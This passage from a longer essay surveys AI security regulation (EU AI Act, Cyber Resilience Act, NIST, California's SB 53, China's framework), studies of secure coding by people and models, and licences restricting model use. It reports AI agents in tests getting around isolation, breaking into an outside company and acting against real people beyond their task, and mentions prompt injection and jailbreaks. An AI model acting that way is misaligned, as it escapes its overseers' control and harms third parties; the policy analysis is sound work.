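The AI Act, which the EU passed in 2024, sets duties by level of risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists the uses that count as high-risk, including software that sorts job applications, scores exams or assists in robotic surgery. Article 15 of the Act applies only to high-risk systems, and a system's classification depends largely on the intended purpose its provider states. Article 15 would usually not cover an ordinary email assistant.

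Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned data, poisoned components, deceptive inputs and attacks on confidentiality. An outside attacker is plainly an unauthorised third party, but a customer who jailbreaks a system they have paid to use arguably is not. The article may therefore not cover jailbreaking, the attack that chatbot developers discuss most.

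The Act requires a level of protection "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Another article requires providers to state in the instructions the level of cybersecurity they have tested. A provider could include an attack success rate and a threat model there, but the Act prescribes no measure and only directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act was due to apply from August 2026, but a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus delayed it. The article will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. No one can enforce it against developers before those dates.

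For most of the listed uses, providers will assess their own systems, although national authorities can investigate and impose fines. For regulated products, the Act relies on the procedures in existing product laws. An AI component of such a product counts as high-risk only if the product law already requires an outside assessor. Jacobs and Kuch argue in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that this reliance neglects risks specific to AI, and they doubt that several of the procedures suit AI systems. Their objection seems right at least for security, because a product harmless enough for its maker to assess may become much easier to attack once it contains a model that reads outside text.

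### The code for the most capable models

The email assistant's developer has probably built it on someone else's general-purpose model. If that model is among the most capable, Article 55 of the AI Act requires its provider to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. These duties have applied since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

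The EU's code of practice gives providers one way to meet these duties. A company that signs it must set a "Security Goal" naming the attackers its measures should stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. The code therefore states a threat model better than most of these documents do. A draft set RAND's SL3 as the minimum security level, but the final text lets the company choose the level, subject to review by the Commission's AI Office.

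This part of the code covers theft of models and unauthorised access to them. It exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. A separate commitment covers jailbreaks and requires safety measures to be sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure. Neither commitment sets a maximum attack success rate.

The code also requires a company to decide who inside it is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains the four roles: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people in those roles need enough staff, money, information and computing power. If someone steals the model's weights, the AI Office can at least ask a named person what went wrong.

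### The Cyber Resilience Act

If the company sells its assistant as an app, a third EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, probably applies. It covers most hardware and software products that connect to a device or network, along with any of the manufacturer's cloud services that the product needs in order to work. Manufacturers must assess the risks, provide security updates, and sell products without "known exploitable vulnerabilities".

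It is unclear how that phrase applies to prompt injection. The Act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could effectively use under practical conditions, and the weakness that Eve's hidden instruction exploits seems to fit. If every such weakness counted, the company could hardly sell an assistant that both reads strangers' email and sends files, unless something outside the model checked where the files went. But the duty depends on the manufacturer's own risk assessment and applies only "where applicable", so a manufacturer might argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

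The main duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act begin on 11 December 2027. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product. Standards could make the other duties more precise. In August, Poireault (2026) reported in *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* that ETSI had begun the approval process for 17 of them. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* dates the first standard's publication to 18 November. Most manufacturers will assess their own products, but makers of firewalls and some other sensitive products need an outside assessor.

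If a high-risk AI system is also a product under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets that Act's essential requirements, regulators will treat it as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the EU AI Act.

### American guidance and California's law

In the United States, NIST publishes voluntary guidance for developers. Its March 2025 classification of attacks on machine learning sorts them partly by the attacker's aim. Three of the aims are to undermine the classic security properties of availability, integrity and confidentiality. For generative AI, NIST added a fourth, "misuse enablement", in which an attacker bypasses restrictions to make the system produce forbidden output. NIST therefore counts a jailbreak as an attack on the system even if nobody is harmed. Known defences have limits, which the document also discusses, so a developer who applies them all still cannot guarantee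 that a system is secure.

NIST has since worked on more practical guidance. In August 2025 it proposed adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate selections for uses such as single agents and groups of agents. In December it published a preliminary draft that applies its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. In January 2026, six months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, its AI centre asked the public how to secure agents, including in cases where a model pursues the wrong goal without any hostile input.

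California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been binding since January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, which must describe how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

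SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable but sets no minimum for them. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but a company that promises modest security and provides it has complied. Singhal objects that such laws give legal force to standards that companies wrote for themselves. That is a fair description of the law's limits, although employees and regulators can check a company's conduct against a published promise.

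The duty to report "critical safety incidents" also has a gap. The clause on theft covers a theft of weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence agency copied a model without hurting anyone, that clause would not require the company to report it.

### China's framework

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, now in its third version (September 2026), comes from the national committee for cybersecurity standards. Its Chinese title uses *anquan*, which means both safety and security, and the framework covers both. The second version, from 2025, covered flaws in the technology, risks from its use, and wider effects on society. As Singhal notes, it also included a warning that future systems may "pose risks of competing with humanity for control". An AI system can therefore be both something developers have to protect and a threat in itself.

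The framework is guidance and sets no numerical threshold. A technical document that the same committee issued in 2024 for chatbots and other generative services does set one. Among other tests, a service must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer. ETSI's requirement to test has no such pass mark. But the 95% threshold measures average rather than worst-case performance, so a service could pass while answering one in 20 of the forbidden questions.

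### The requirements compared

| Document | What developers must protect | Against whom | Who judges | How a compliant system can still be insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 (voluntary) | AI systems, their data, models and prompts | Attackers in general, with no stated level of skill | The company or an assessor | The operator can accept a high risk to save money |
| AI Act, Article 15 (from December 2027) | The use, outputs and performance of high-risk systems | Unauthorised third parties | Usually the provider; an outside assessor for some systems | "Appropriate" protection may fail, and a paying user may not count as an attacker |
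| EU code, security part (one way to meet Article 55) | The most capable models and their infrastructure | Attackers whom the company names, including insiders and non-state outsiders | The company, with review by the AI Office | A state may steal the weights if the company's goal does not cover states |
| Cyber Resilience Act (mainly from December 2027) | Connected products and the data they handle | Anyone who could exploit a vulnerability | Usually the manufacturer; an outside assessor for sensitive products | The duties depend on the manufacturer's own risk assessment |
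| NIST guidance (voluntary) | AI systems, their data and their restrictions on misuse | Attackers sorted by aim, knowledge and abilities | The organisation that uses it | Known defences have limits |
| California's SB 53 | Unreleased weights | Insiders and outsiders | The company sets its measures; the attorney general enforces them | The company may have promised too little |
| China's framework (voluntary; 2025 version) | AI systems, their users and society | Attackers, careless users and the systems themselves | The organisation that uses it | It gives no measurable threshold |

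No document in the table supplies a complete security claim that a tester could refute, but a developer could write one and use it to meet several of these requirements. For the email assistant, an ETSI assessor could test the claim about unapproved addresses under 5.1.2-2, and the manufacturer could use the same claim to help justify its risk assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act.

### Whether older security practice is enough

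Officials and campaigners disagree about how much new practice developers need. Britain's AI Security Institute says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) that progress in AI has outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks. It is especially concerned about risks that now arise during development, before release. The institute wants to work out better practices with developers, which could later inform formal standards, but it does not seek to impose requirements.

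The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, puts more weight on what engineers already know. *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026) argues that AI companies could have prevented the year's break-ins with long-standing precautions. It also blames poor monitoring for the companies' failure to detect most of them until long afterwards. In September, *EFF to Lawmakers* (Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly, 2026) had said that stronger isolation and monitoring could have prevented or limited the attack on Hugging Face. It also called for new laws to focus on demonstrated risks and gaps in existing law.

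The institute's experience supports much of the EFF's case. In August it reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people outside their task. The institute had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a human attacker. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute responded by pausing its riskiest tests, tightening control of internet access, starting to monitor tests as they ran, and reconsidering their design. A security engineer 20 years ago would have been familiar with the first two changes.

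OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that the company's models, running with reduced safeguards for a test, got around controls meant to isolate them. The company now wants governments to require developers, hosting services, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. An instruction to use isolation would not have been enough, because OpenAI already had some in place. It also needed to know how strong the isolation had to be against hundreds of capable agents working together. The AI Security Institute's worry on this point is justified.

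ETSI's standard would have helped only partly. It requires developers to keep separate, restricted environments for development, though mainly to protect training data. It recommends, but does not require, that operators analyse their logs, the kind of monitoring McKinney and Python found lacking. Because it treats AI systems chiefly as things to protect, it has no provision aimed at protecting an outside company from an agent under test.

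Older security practices do less against prompt injection, since even designs that build on them, such as CaMeL and FIDES, leave the model itself vulnerable to Eve's instruction. The EFF's argument is therefore strongest for the break-ins that led to it.

In Britain, companies still decide how much protection is enough. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found in November that the country had no legislative framework for the safety of the most capable models. It listed ten gaps, including no definition of acceptable risk, no independent checks on companies' safety claims, and no powers to stop a release. The AI Security Institute is not a regulator, so it depends on companies to give it access voluntarily. The committee wants the government, answerable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept.

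## Whether intending security makes a system more secure

Standards and laws leave companies to decide how much protection is enough, so a lot depends on whether a company wants a secure system. To test the effect of wanting one, Alena Naiakshina and colleagues at the University of Bonn asked some programmers for secure code and gave others the same task without mentioning security. Other researchers have made similar comparisons with AI models that write code. When asked for security, programmers attempt it far more often and models usually write safer code, but both still produce a lot of code that an attacker can break.

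### From an aim to a working system

If the company behind Alice's email assistant decides that the assistant should be secure, somebody has to turn that goal into a requirement, such as a rule that mail goes only to approved addresses. Meeting the requirement then takes money and time that could go to other features. A manager with two engineers to spare for a month may have them add a calendar instead of an address check, since customers will notice the calendar.

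A requirement such as refusing to help with bombs depends on meaning, so engineers have to train a model to follow it, and they control the result less closely than they would with ordinary code. Singhal compares training to a speed bump, which the sociologist Bruno Latour described as an engineer's instruction to slow down that still works after the engineer has gone home. Training also preserves the judgements of people who have left, but it changes those judgements, and the model may behave in ways that none of those people expected.

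A safeguard can also stop working without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal website, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic had overlooked the gap, and afterwards judged its earlier record on chemical and biological risks less favourably. Isolation can fail in the same way, and Anthropic partly attributed its models' break-ins during tests to "a failure of operational security".

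Finally, someone has to act on the test results. In August 2026, X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that OpenAI had delayed the release of a model, citing a safety review. A company behind its rivals might see similar results and release its model anyway.

### Asking programmers for secure password storage

If a website stores passwords exactly as users type them, a thief who copies the database can read them all. A careful programmer instead stores a hash of each password, a string that is easy to compute from the password but impractical to turn back into it. Before hashing, the programmer adds a random value called a salt, so two users with the same password get different hashes. Good hashing methods are also deliberately slow, so a thief can't test billions of guesses quickly.

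In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues gave 20 computer science students a day to write the registration code for a university social network. They told ten to store the passwords securely and told the other ten that the study was about how easy some Java tools were to use. The researchers scored each solution out of seven, with six points meaning that it followed industry best practice.

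None of the ten students who weren't asked for security protected the passwords at all. Of the ten who were asked, seven hashed them and four scored six points. Asking for security doesn't seem to have made the programs much less likely to work, since eight of the ten in that group could store a user's data, compared with seven in the other group. However, one of the four best solutions did not work.

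Lack of skill does not explain the difference. In a pilot study, some students who had ignored security went back and added it after reading survey questions about password storage. In the main study, one student who claimed the highest possible knowledge of the subject scored zero because nobody had asked for security. The student with the lowest security expertise of all 20 was asked for it and scored six.

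Students might behave differently in a real job. Of the 28 students who produced insecure solutions across this study and a follow-up, 15 said they would have stored the passwords securely for an employer. To test this, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues posed as a start-up and hired freelance programmers online for €100 or €200 (*If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, 2019). Forty-three submitted usable work, but the researchers left one out of the statistics because he suspected a study.

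| Programmers | Asked for security? | Number | Hashed the passwords | Scored 6 of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students (2017) | Yes | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Students (2017) | No | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Freelancers (2019), first submission | Yes | 21 | 13 | 5 |
| Freelancers (2019), first submission | No | 21 | 4 | 2 |

The freelancers thought they were working for a real company, yet only four of the 21 who weren't asked for security hashed the passwords, compared with 13 of those who were asked. This difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.03 after correction for multiple tests), and it shows that asking leads more programmers to try. It is weaker evidence that asking leads to good security, because Naiakshina and colleagues counted any hashing as secure. Five of the 13 used MD5, an outdated and very fast hash function, without a salt. If only submissions that scored six points or more are counted,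 the difference shrinks to five who were asked against two who weren't, which could easily be chance in groups this small.

The researchers then asked 18 freelancers whose submissions had left passwords unprotected to store them securely. Twelve switched to hashing. Three used encryption with a key, which a thief who finds the key can undo, and three used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse without a key. One of the Base64 users said, "It is very tough to decrypt." The three who used Base64 presumably wanted to do what the client asked but didn't know how.

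In the same study, when the job offer mentioned security, 11 of 31 freelancers accepted it at €100 and 14 of 20 at €200. When it didn't, 12 of 18 accepted at €100. One freelancer asked for another €20 to add protection later. Programmers seem to regard security as extra work and expect extra pay for it, although the higher pay had no clear effect on how secure the code was.

Writing down the aim in more detail may help a little. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) compared developers who wrote a specification before their password-storage code with others who did not. Writing a specification had a small positive effect, but many developers still stored passwords insecurely while believing they followed best practice.

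Tools made a more visible difference. Half of the students used Spring, a software framework with a ready-made function for storing passwords. Nearly all the Spring users who attempted security scored six points, while those who had to assemble the parts themselves scored from two to six. But the function was optional, so none of the Spring users in the 2017 study used it unless someone had asked for security.

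### Reminding AI models about security

Many people now ask an AI model for a program and never read the code, a practice known as vibe coding. If they don't mention security, the code is only as secure as the model makes it by default. *Specification Before Generation* (2026) cites tests in which the security company Veracode had more than 100 models write code without security instructions. The code passed 56% of the security tests, and that rate has hardly changed since Veracode's first measurements.

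Models, like the students, tend to get a program working and leave out its protection. *HardSecBench* (2026) tested hardware code written by models and gave them feedback on whatever didn't work. Most functional faults disappeared after one or two rounds, but security hardly improved. An unprotected program can do everything its user wants, so the feedback rarely pointed to the missing protection.

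To find out whether a reminder helps, testers have to check whether the code works as well as whether it is secure, because a program that refuses every request is hard to attack but useless. *BaxBench* (2025) checks both, with 392 tasks in which a model writes the server side of a web application. In the original tests of 11 models, even the leading ones rarely wrote code that was both correct and secure.

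*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) used BaxBench tasks to compare ordinary prompts with prompts that included written security requirements. Of the programs that worked, 86% resisted every attack with the requirements, compared with 65% without them. The number of programs that both worked and resisted every attack rose only from 17 to 18 out of 28. These figures imply that about 26 programs worked without the requirements and about 21 with them, so most of the rise in the percentage came from having fewer working programs.

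The results were similar when an AI agent wrote the code. With one web framework, the share of working programs that resisted attack rose from 70% to 83%, but the number of programs that both worked and resisted attack fell from 16 to 15. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, found a more extreme case. The method with the best security score among working programs often achieved that score by breaking code that had worked before. The useful figure for a buyer is the share of all tasks that produce a working, secure program.

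A larger test gave a more encouraging result. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) gave four recent models 450 tasks, with and without a sentence asking for code that was "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities". For GPT-5.6-Sol, Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3, the sentence raised the share of programs that were both working and secure by 15 to 21 percentage points, while the share that worked barely changed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not gain as much, and most tasks still ended in insecure code.

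The two results are compatible, because 28 tasks are too few to rule out a gain of 20 points. The kind of model may matter too, since the newest models seem better at adding protection without breaking the program. *RealSec-bench* (2026) tested older models on code from real projects and found no significant overall gain from security guidelines. GPT-4.1 went from 6.7% to 9.5% on the combined measure, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's share of working programs fell from 16.2% to 9.5%.

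Reminders helped with some weaknesses much more than others. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, the three models that improved reached about 50% on tasks about memory errors and file-path handling. They stayed near the bottom on tasks about exposing information and on server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to contact an address of the attacker's choice. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* suggests that the models lack knowledge of secure coding, while *SoK* found that models broadly understand the concepts but often fail to apply them.

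The vague request may be part of the problem. Memory errors are wrong in almost any program, but which data to withhold and which addresses to refuse depend on what the program is for. A user who writes only "make it secure" hasn't told the model either of these things. A more specific request might help, though the BaxBench comparison suggests that detailed requirements can also stop some programs from working.

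### What public promises achieved

A company can also state its aim in public, which gives customers and critics something to hold it to. In May 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched the Secure by Design pledge with 68 software makers as the first signers. They promised to work for a year toward seven goals, including wider use of multi-factor authentication, fewer default passwords and fewer vulnerabilities of common kinds. The pledge is voluntary, and companies report their own progress. Without a comparison with similar companies that did not sign, it is hard to tell whether the pledge caused the improvements they reported.

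Ivanti, which sells software for connecting to company networks from outside, was one of the first to sign the pledge. In January 2025 it disclosed that attackers were exploiting a buffer overflow in that software, a type of programming error that engineers have known about for decades. The faulty code may well have been older than the pledge, so the case doesn't show that the pledge failed, but it does show that buyers can infer little from a signature about a product already on sale.

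At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies made a more specific promise, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They and others that joined later agreed to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. They also agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. In 2025 METR counted 12 companies that had published such frameworks. By then 20 had signed the commitments. The commitments probably led some companies to write down policies that they would otherwise have kept vague or not had, but publishing a framework is the easiest part of the promise to keep and to check.

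In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on an earlier set of promises, their voluntary commitments to the White House, using only what the companies had disclosed. The companies scored much lower on security than on other subjects. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those 11 may have had good protection and kept quiet about it, as security teams often do, but the public could not tell them from companies that had done nothing.

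Companies can also change their promises. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy abandons the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. He also lists decisions that he says were good for safety but costly to the company, such as its strict biological safeguards and its delay of Mythos.

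These decisions are better evidence of Anthropic's intentions than a published policy, because Anthropic gave something up to make them. Mowshowitz accepts that it gave up a lot, though he thinks other considerations forced several of the decisions. But a buyer who relied on the old commitment to stop can no longer do so, whatever the company's reasons for dropping it.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's judgement

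Outsiders can also check whether the company has judged its own risks correctly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) breaks its argument into separate claims, which makes it easier to check. Two of these claims are that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not want.

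In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by three of its staff. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

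If the reviewers are right, the risk was low in July mainly because Anthropic's models had limited capabilities. The company meant its safeguards to keep the risk low, and they may have helped, but keeping it low would depend more on them as the models became more capable.

The review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers say their conclusions did not change while the company checked the text.

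METR had far more access for a second review in November, which covered the risk from AI that automates research and development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated AI research since the previous report, so it both set the threshold and judged whether its models had crossed it.

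Outsiders can check only part of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate reason, but readers still have to trust METR's account of the redacted evidence.

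METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had made a similar criticism of the company's February report, concluding that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. A developer can therefore be right about its risks but have weak evidence. Good intentions do not strengthen that evidence, and they may make the developer less likely to notice that it is weak.

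### What a developer's intention decides

In the formal claim set out earlier, the developer's intention determines *A*, the set of authorised states. A message to Eve is a breach if the company wants the assistant to send mail only to approved addresses, but it may be allowed if the company wants the assistant to write to anyone.

The EU AI Act gives the developer's aim legal weight through the term "intended purpose". This means the use that the provider intends, including the context and conditions, but only as described in its instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documents. Suppose a company sells a chatbot for drafting letters, and a recruiter uses it to rank job applicants, a high-risk use that the company did not offer it for. The Act can then make the recruiter responsible for the provider's duties, because the recruiter changed the system's purpose.

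The states an attacker can reach depend on the software, the permissions and the attacker. If a careful company and a careless one ship identical assistants, an attacker's email will work equally well against both. The careful company's intentions may lead it to repair its assistant sooner, but until it does, both assistants are equally insecure.

Incentives can also work against the aim of security. The security engineer Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) that many systems are insecure because the people who could protect them don't bear the cost of failure. In his example, when an American customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and suffered waves of fraud.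 American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security.

Anderson also explained why a software company may put security off. The first product to attract many users can be hard to displace, so a company has reason to release early and fix problems later. Buyers often can't tell a secure product from an insecure one, and so won't pay more for the secure one. An AI developer that sincerely wants security faces the same pressures if its customers compare models mainly by price and ability.

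Even a well-funded defender is at a disadvantage. Anderson illustrated this with arithmetic like the following. Suppose a large program has a million exploitable mistakes, and it takes about 1,000 hours of searching to find one. An attacker who searches for 1,000 hours finds about one. A defender who searches for 10 million hours finds about 10,000, or 1% of the total, so there is a 99% chance that the defender has missed the one the attacker found. The example assumes that all the mistakes are equally hard to find. If some are easier, both sides will tend to find the same ones and the defender will do better. Designs that block whole classes of attack, such as an address check outside the model, also help because the defender doesn't have to find every mistake first.

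Developers can also want security for a harmful purpose. A criminal group might run a chatbot that writes fraudulent emails, limit it to members, encrypt its records and keep it patched. If outsiders can't get in, the system meets its owner's policy and is secure by the policy-based definition. The people it defrauds are no better off, and the police may find it harder to stop. A buyer or regulator therefore has to ask separately whether a developer wants security and whether it wants to avoid harm.

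Intending security still matters, because programmers rarely add it unless someone asks for it. Across the two student studies, none of the 20 participants who weren't asked stored the passwords securely, while 12 of the 20 who were asked added some protection. A developer that doesn't intend security probably won't write the requirement, pay for the work or test the result. On this evidence, intention is nearly necessary for security, at least when a programmer has to take a deliberate extra step, but far from sufficient.

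The person who intends security need not be the one who writes the program. Freelancers who chose bcrypt, a widely used method for hashing passwords, got a random salt automatically because bcrypt's developers had thought about salts. Of the 17 freelancers who used other hash functions that did not require a salt, only three added one.

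## How use-restricting licences are meant to work, and whether courts would enforce them

Developers can't supervise how other people use an open-weight model after its release, so many try to control it with a use-restricting licence, which permits any use except listed purposes such as fraud or harassment. Companies attach similar lists, called acceptable use policies, to their hosted models. A licence doesn't change what a model can do, so in terms of the formal security claim, it doesn't shrink the set of reachable states. It helps only if users comply voluntarily or someone can enforce it.

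### From a right to a remedy

The legal mechanism behind these licences comes from ordinary software. Robert Jacobsen ran a volunteer project that wrote model railway software, and copyright gave him the right to stop others from copying its files. His licence let anyone copy and change the files if they kept the authors' names and marked their changes. Matthew Katzer's company used some of the files in a commercial product without the names. In Jacobsen v. Katzer (2008), an American appeals court held that the licence terms were enforceable copyright conditions. Copying in breach of them could therefore be infringement, which a judge can order the copier to stop, even though Jacobsen gave the software away.

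If Jacobsen hadn't held the copyright in the code, Katzer wouldn't have needed his permission and could have ignored the licence's conditions.

Some licence terms have less force than Jacobsen's. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) distinguishes conditions from covenants. A condition limits the permission itself, so breaking it may infringe copyright. A covenant is a promise, so breaking it is only a breach of contract. In 2010 another appeals court looked for a connection between the broken term and the rights copyright gives, such as the right to copy. Jacobsen's terms concerned how people copied and changed his files. A ban on spreading propaganda concerns what people do with a program's output, so a court might call it a covenant even if the developer clearly owned the program.

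### The RAIL proposal

Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, propose using licences to restrict how people use AI. They call these Responsible AI Licences, or RAILs, and first published the idea in 2020. Companies had issued ethical guidelines that nobody could enforce, and governments were slow to pass laws. A worried developer could withhold a model, as OpenAI at first did with the full version of its language model GPT-2, but then other researchers couldn't check it or build on it. A licence seemed to let developers share a model and still rule out some uses.

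Contractor and colleagues' example licence adapts Apache 2.0, a common permissive licence. It lets the user copy, change and distribute the software for free, but lists forbidden uses. Its pass-on clause requires anyone who distributes any part of the software to include a complete copy of the licence. They compare this clause to one in the GNU General Public License (GPL), which uses copyright to keep changed versions of free software free. In a RAIL, the clause should ensure that every copy comes with the list of forbidden uses.

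If a user breaks the restrictions, the licensor may end the licence, demand that the user return or destroy every copy, and disable the software through instructions built into it. These remedies work poorly for open weights, because a file of numbers can't run instructions to disable itself, and someone who has already ignored the licence may not delete the file on request. The licensor may also post a notice of the violation on its website for a year, although the clause as drafted names the licensor as the violator, presumably by mistake.

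BigScience, an international group of researchers, used a RAIL in 2022 for its language model BLOOM. Anyone who passes on BLOOM, or a model made from it, has to write the use restrictions into their own agreement with the next user. Each recipient should then have a contract with whoever supplied the model, which goes further than enclosing a copy of the licence. The image generator Stable Diffusion came out the same year under a closely related licence.

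Meta's licence for its Llama models works much like a RAIL, though it isn't one. Users must follow Meta's acceptable use policy and give a copy of the agreement to anyone they pass the model to. Meta has cited the policy to officials as a safeguard. In 2024 a US agency asked whether open models could make AI less fair in areas such as health care and housing. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta, in its answer, said it had published guides to responsible use and that its Llama 2 policy prohibits specific high-risk uses.

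### What the clauses forbid

A user can obey a licence only if they can tell what it forbids. The example licence from Contractor and colleagues forbids using the software to "enable the distribution of untrustworthy information, lies or propaganda". It doesn't define propaganda, so a campaign manager who wants help with a one-sided leaflet has to guess whether the licence allows it. Another clause forbids users to "imitate human characteristics and cause third party confusion" between AI systems and people. Nearly every chatbot imitates human writing, so a breach depends on the confusion. The clause doesn't specify how many people must be confused or for how long.

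Stable Diffusion's 2022 licence forbids using the model "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation". This ban is clearer, since a clinic that used the model to interpret X-rays would plainly break it. But it also forbids good medical uses, and Henderson and Lemley think blanket bans on medical diagnosis could do harm if they became widespread.

The clearest clauses describe a model's technical limits. Contractor and colleagues based some examples on AI FactSheets, documents in which developers describe how they trained a model and where it performs badly. One weather model was trained on data from the north-eastern United States and made poor forecasts elsewhere, so the matching clause forbids using it to forecast weather outside that region. A judge could apply the clause by checking which place the forecast was for. The clause resembles the operational design domain that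 Khlaaf recommends, but it addresses only one danger. Clauses that address many dangers at once, such as one about lies and propaganda, define each of them only vaguely.

Even companies with lawyers can disagree about a limit on use. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) describes a dispute between Fastcase, a legal data supplier, and Alexi, which uses AI for legal research. Fastcase accused Alexi of using its data in ways the licence didn't allow. Alexi replied that the agreement was never meant to keep the data out of its generative AI product. Fastcase then ended the licence and sued for breach of contract, among other claims. That agreement covered one customer and one collection of data, whereas a RAIL has to make sense to anyone who downloads a model for any purpose.

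### The open-source objection

The open-source movement objects even to clearly drafted restrictions on use. Its Open Source Definition bars licences from discriminating against any person, group or field of endeavour. A licence that excludes the police or weapons research therefore isn't open source, even if the code is public and free. The well-known licence for JSON, a format for exchanging data, adds one such restriction to a permissive text: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." Contractor and colleagues accept that this sentence breaks the definition, and add that most users can probably convince themselves that they aren't doing evil. In 2023 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition, said that Meta's Llama 2 licence wasn't open source either.

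The objection is partly practical, because a program may contain hundreds of components by different authors. If each author added a list of forbidden uses, anyone who combined the components would have to obey every list. Some licences are also incompatible with each other. Version 3 of the GPL does not let people add restrictions when they pass on code, so nobody who receives code under it can pass that code on under a RAIL. Apache 2.0 does allow new terms on modified versions.

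Restrictions may also discourage people from contributing to a project. Contractor and colleagues cite research in which permissive licences attracted more contributions and sometimes led developers to abandon competing projects with stricter terms. If the same happens with AI models, the main effect of forbidding harmful uses may be that users switch to a rival model without restrictions.

### Whether there is anything to license

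Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue that many AI licences lack the right that other licences depend on, because American copyright law probably protects neither a model's outputs nor its weights.

The US Copyright Office registers only works with a human author. In 2023 it compared a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist, because the user describes what they want and the system determines how it is produced. A user who heavily reworks an output may own the result, but the office would not count anything the developer contributed as authorship. Most developers' terms give the outputs to the user anyway.

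The case against copyright in weights is similar. Developers choose the training data and method, but the learning procedure sets the billions of individual numbers. Weights are also functional, and the American statute excludes any "procedure, process, system, method of operation" from protection. A developer could reply that courts have protected object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, since the 1980s, although people rarely write it by hand. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler translates object code from a program a person wrote, whereas weights have no such source. This seems right, but a court could still disagree, because people make many choices in training and someone who downloads a model copies all of it.

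A developer might try three other arguments:

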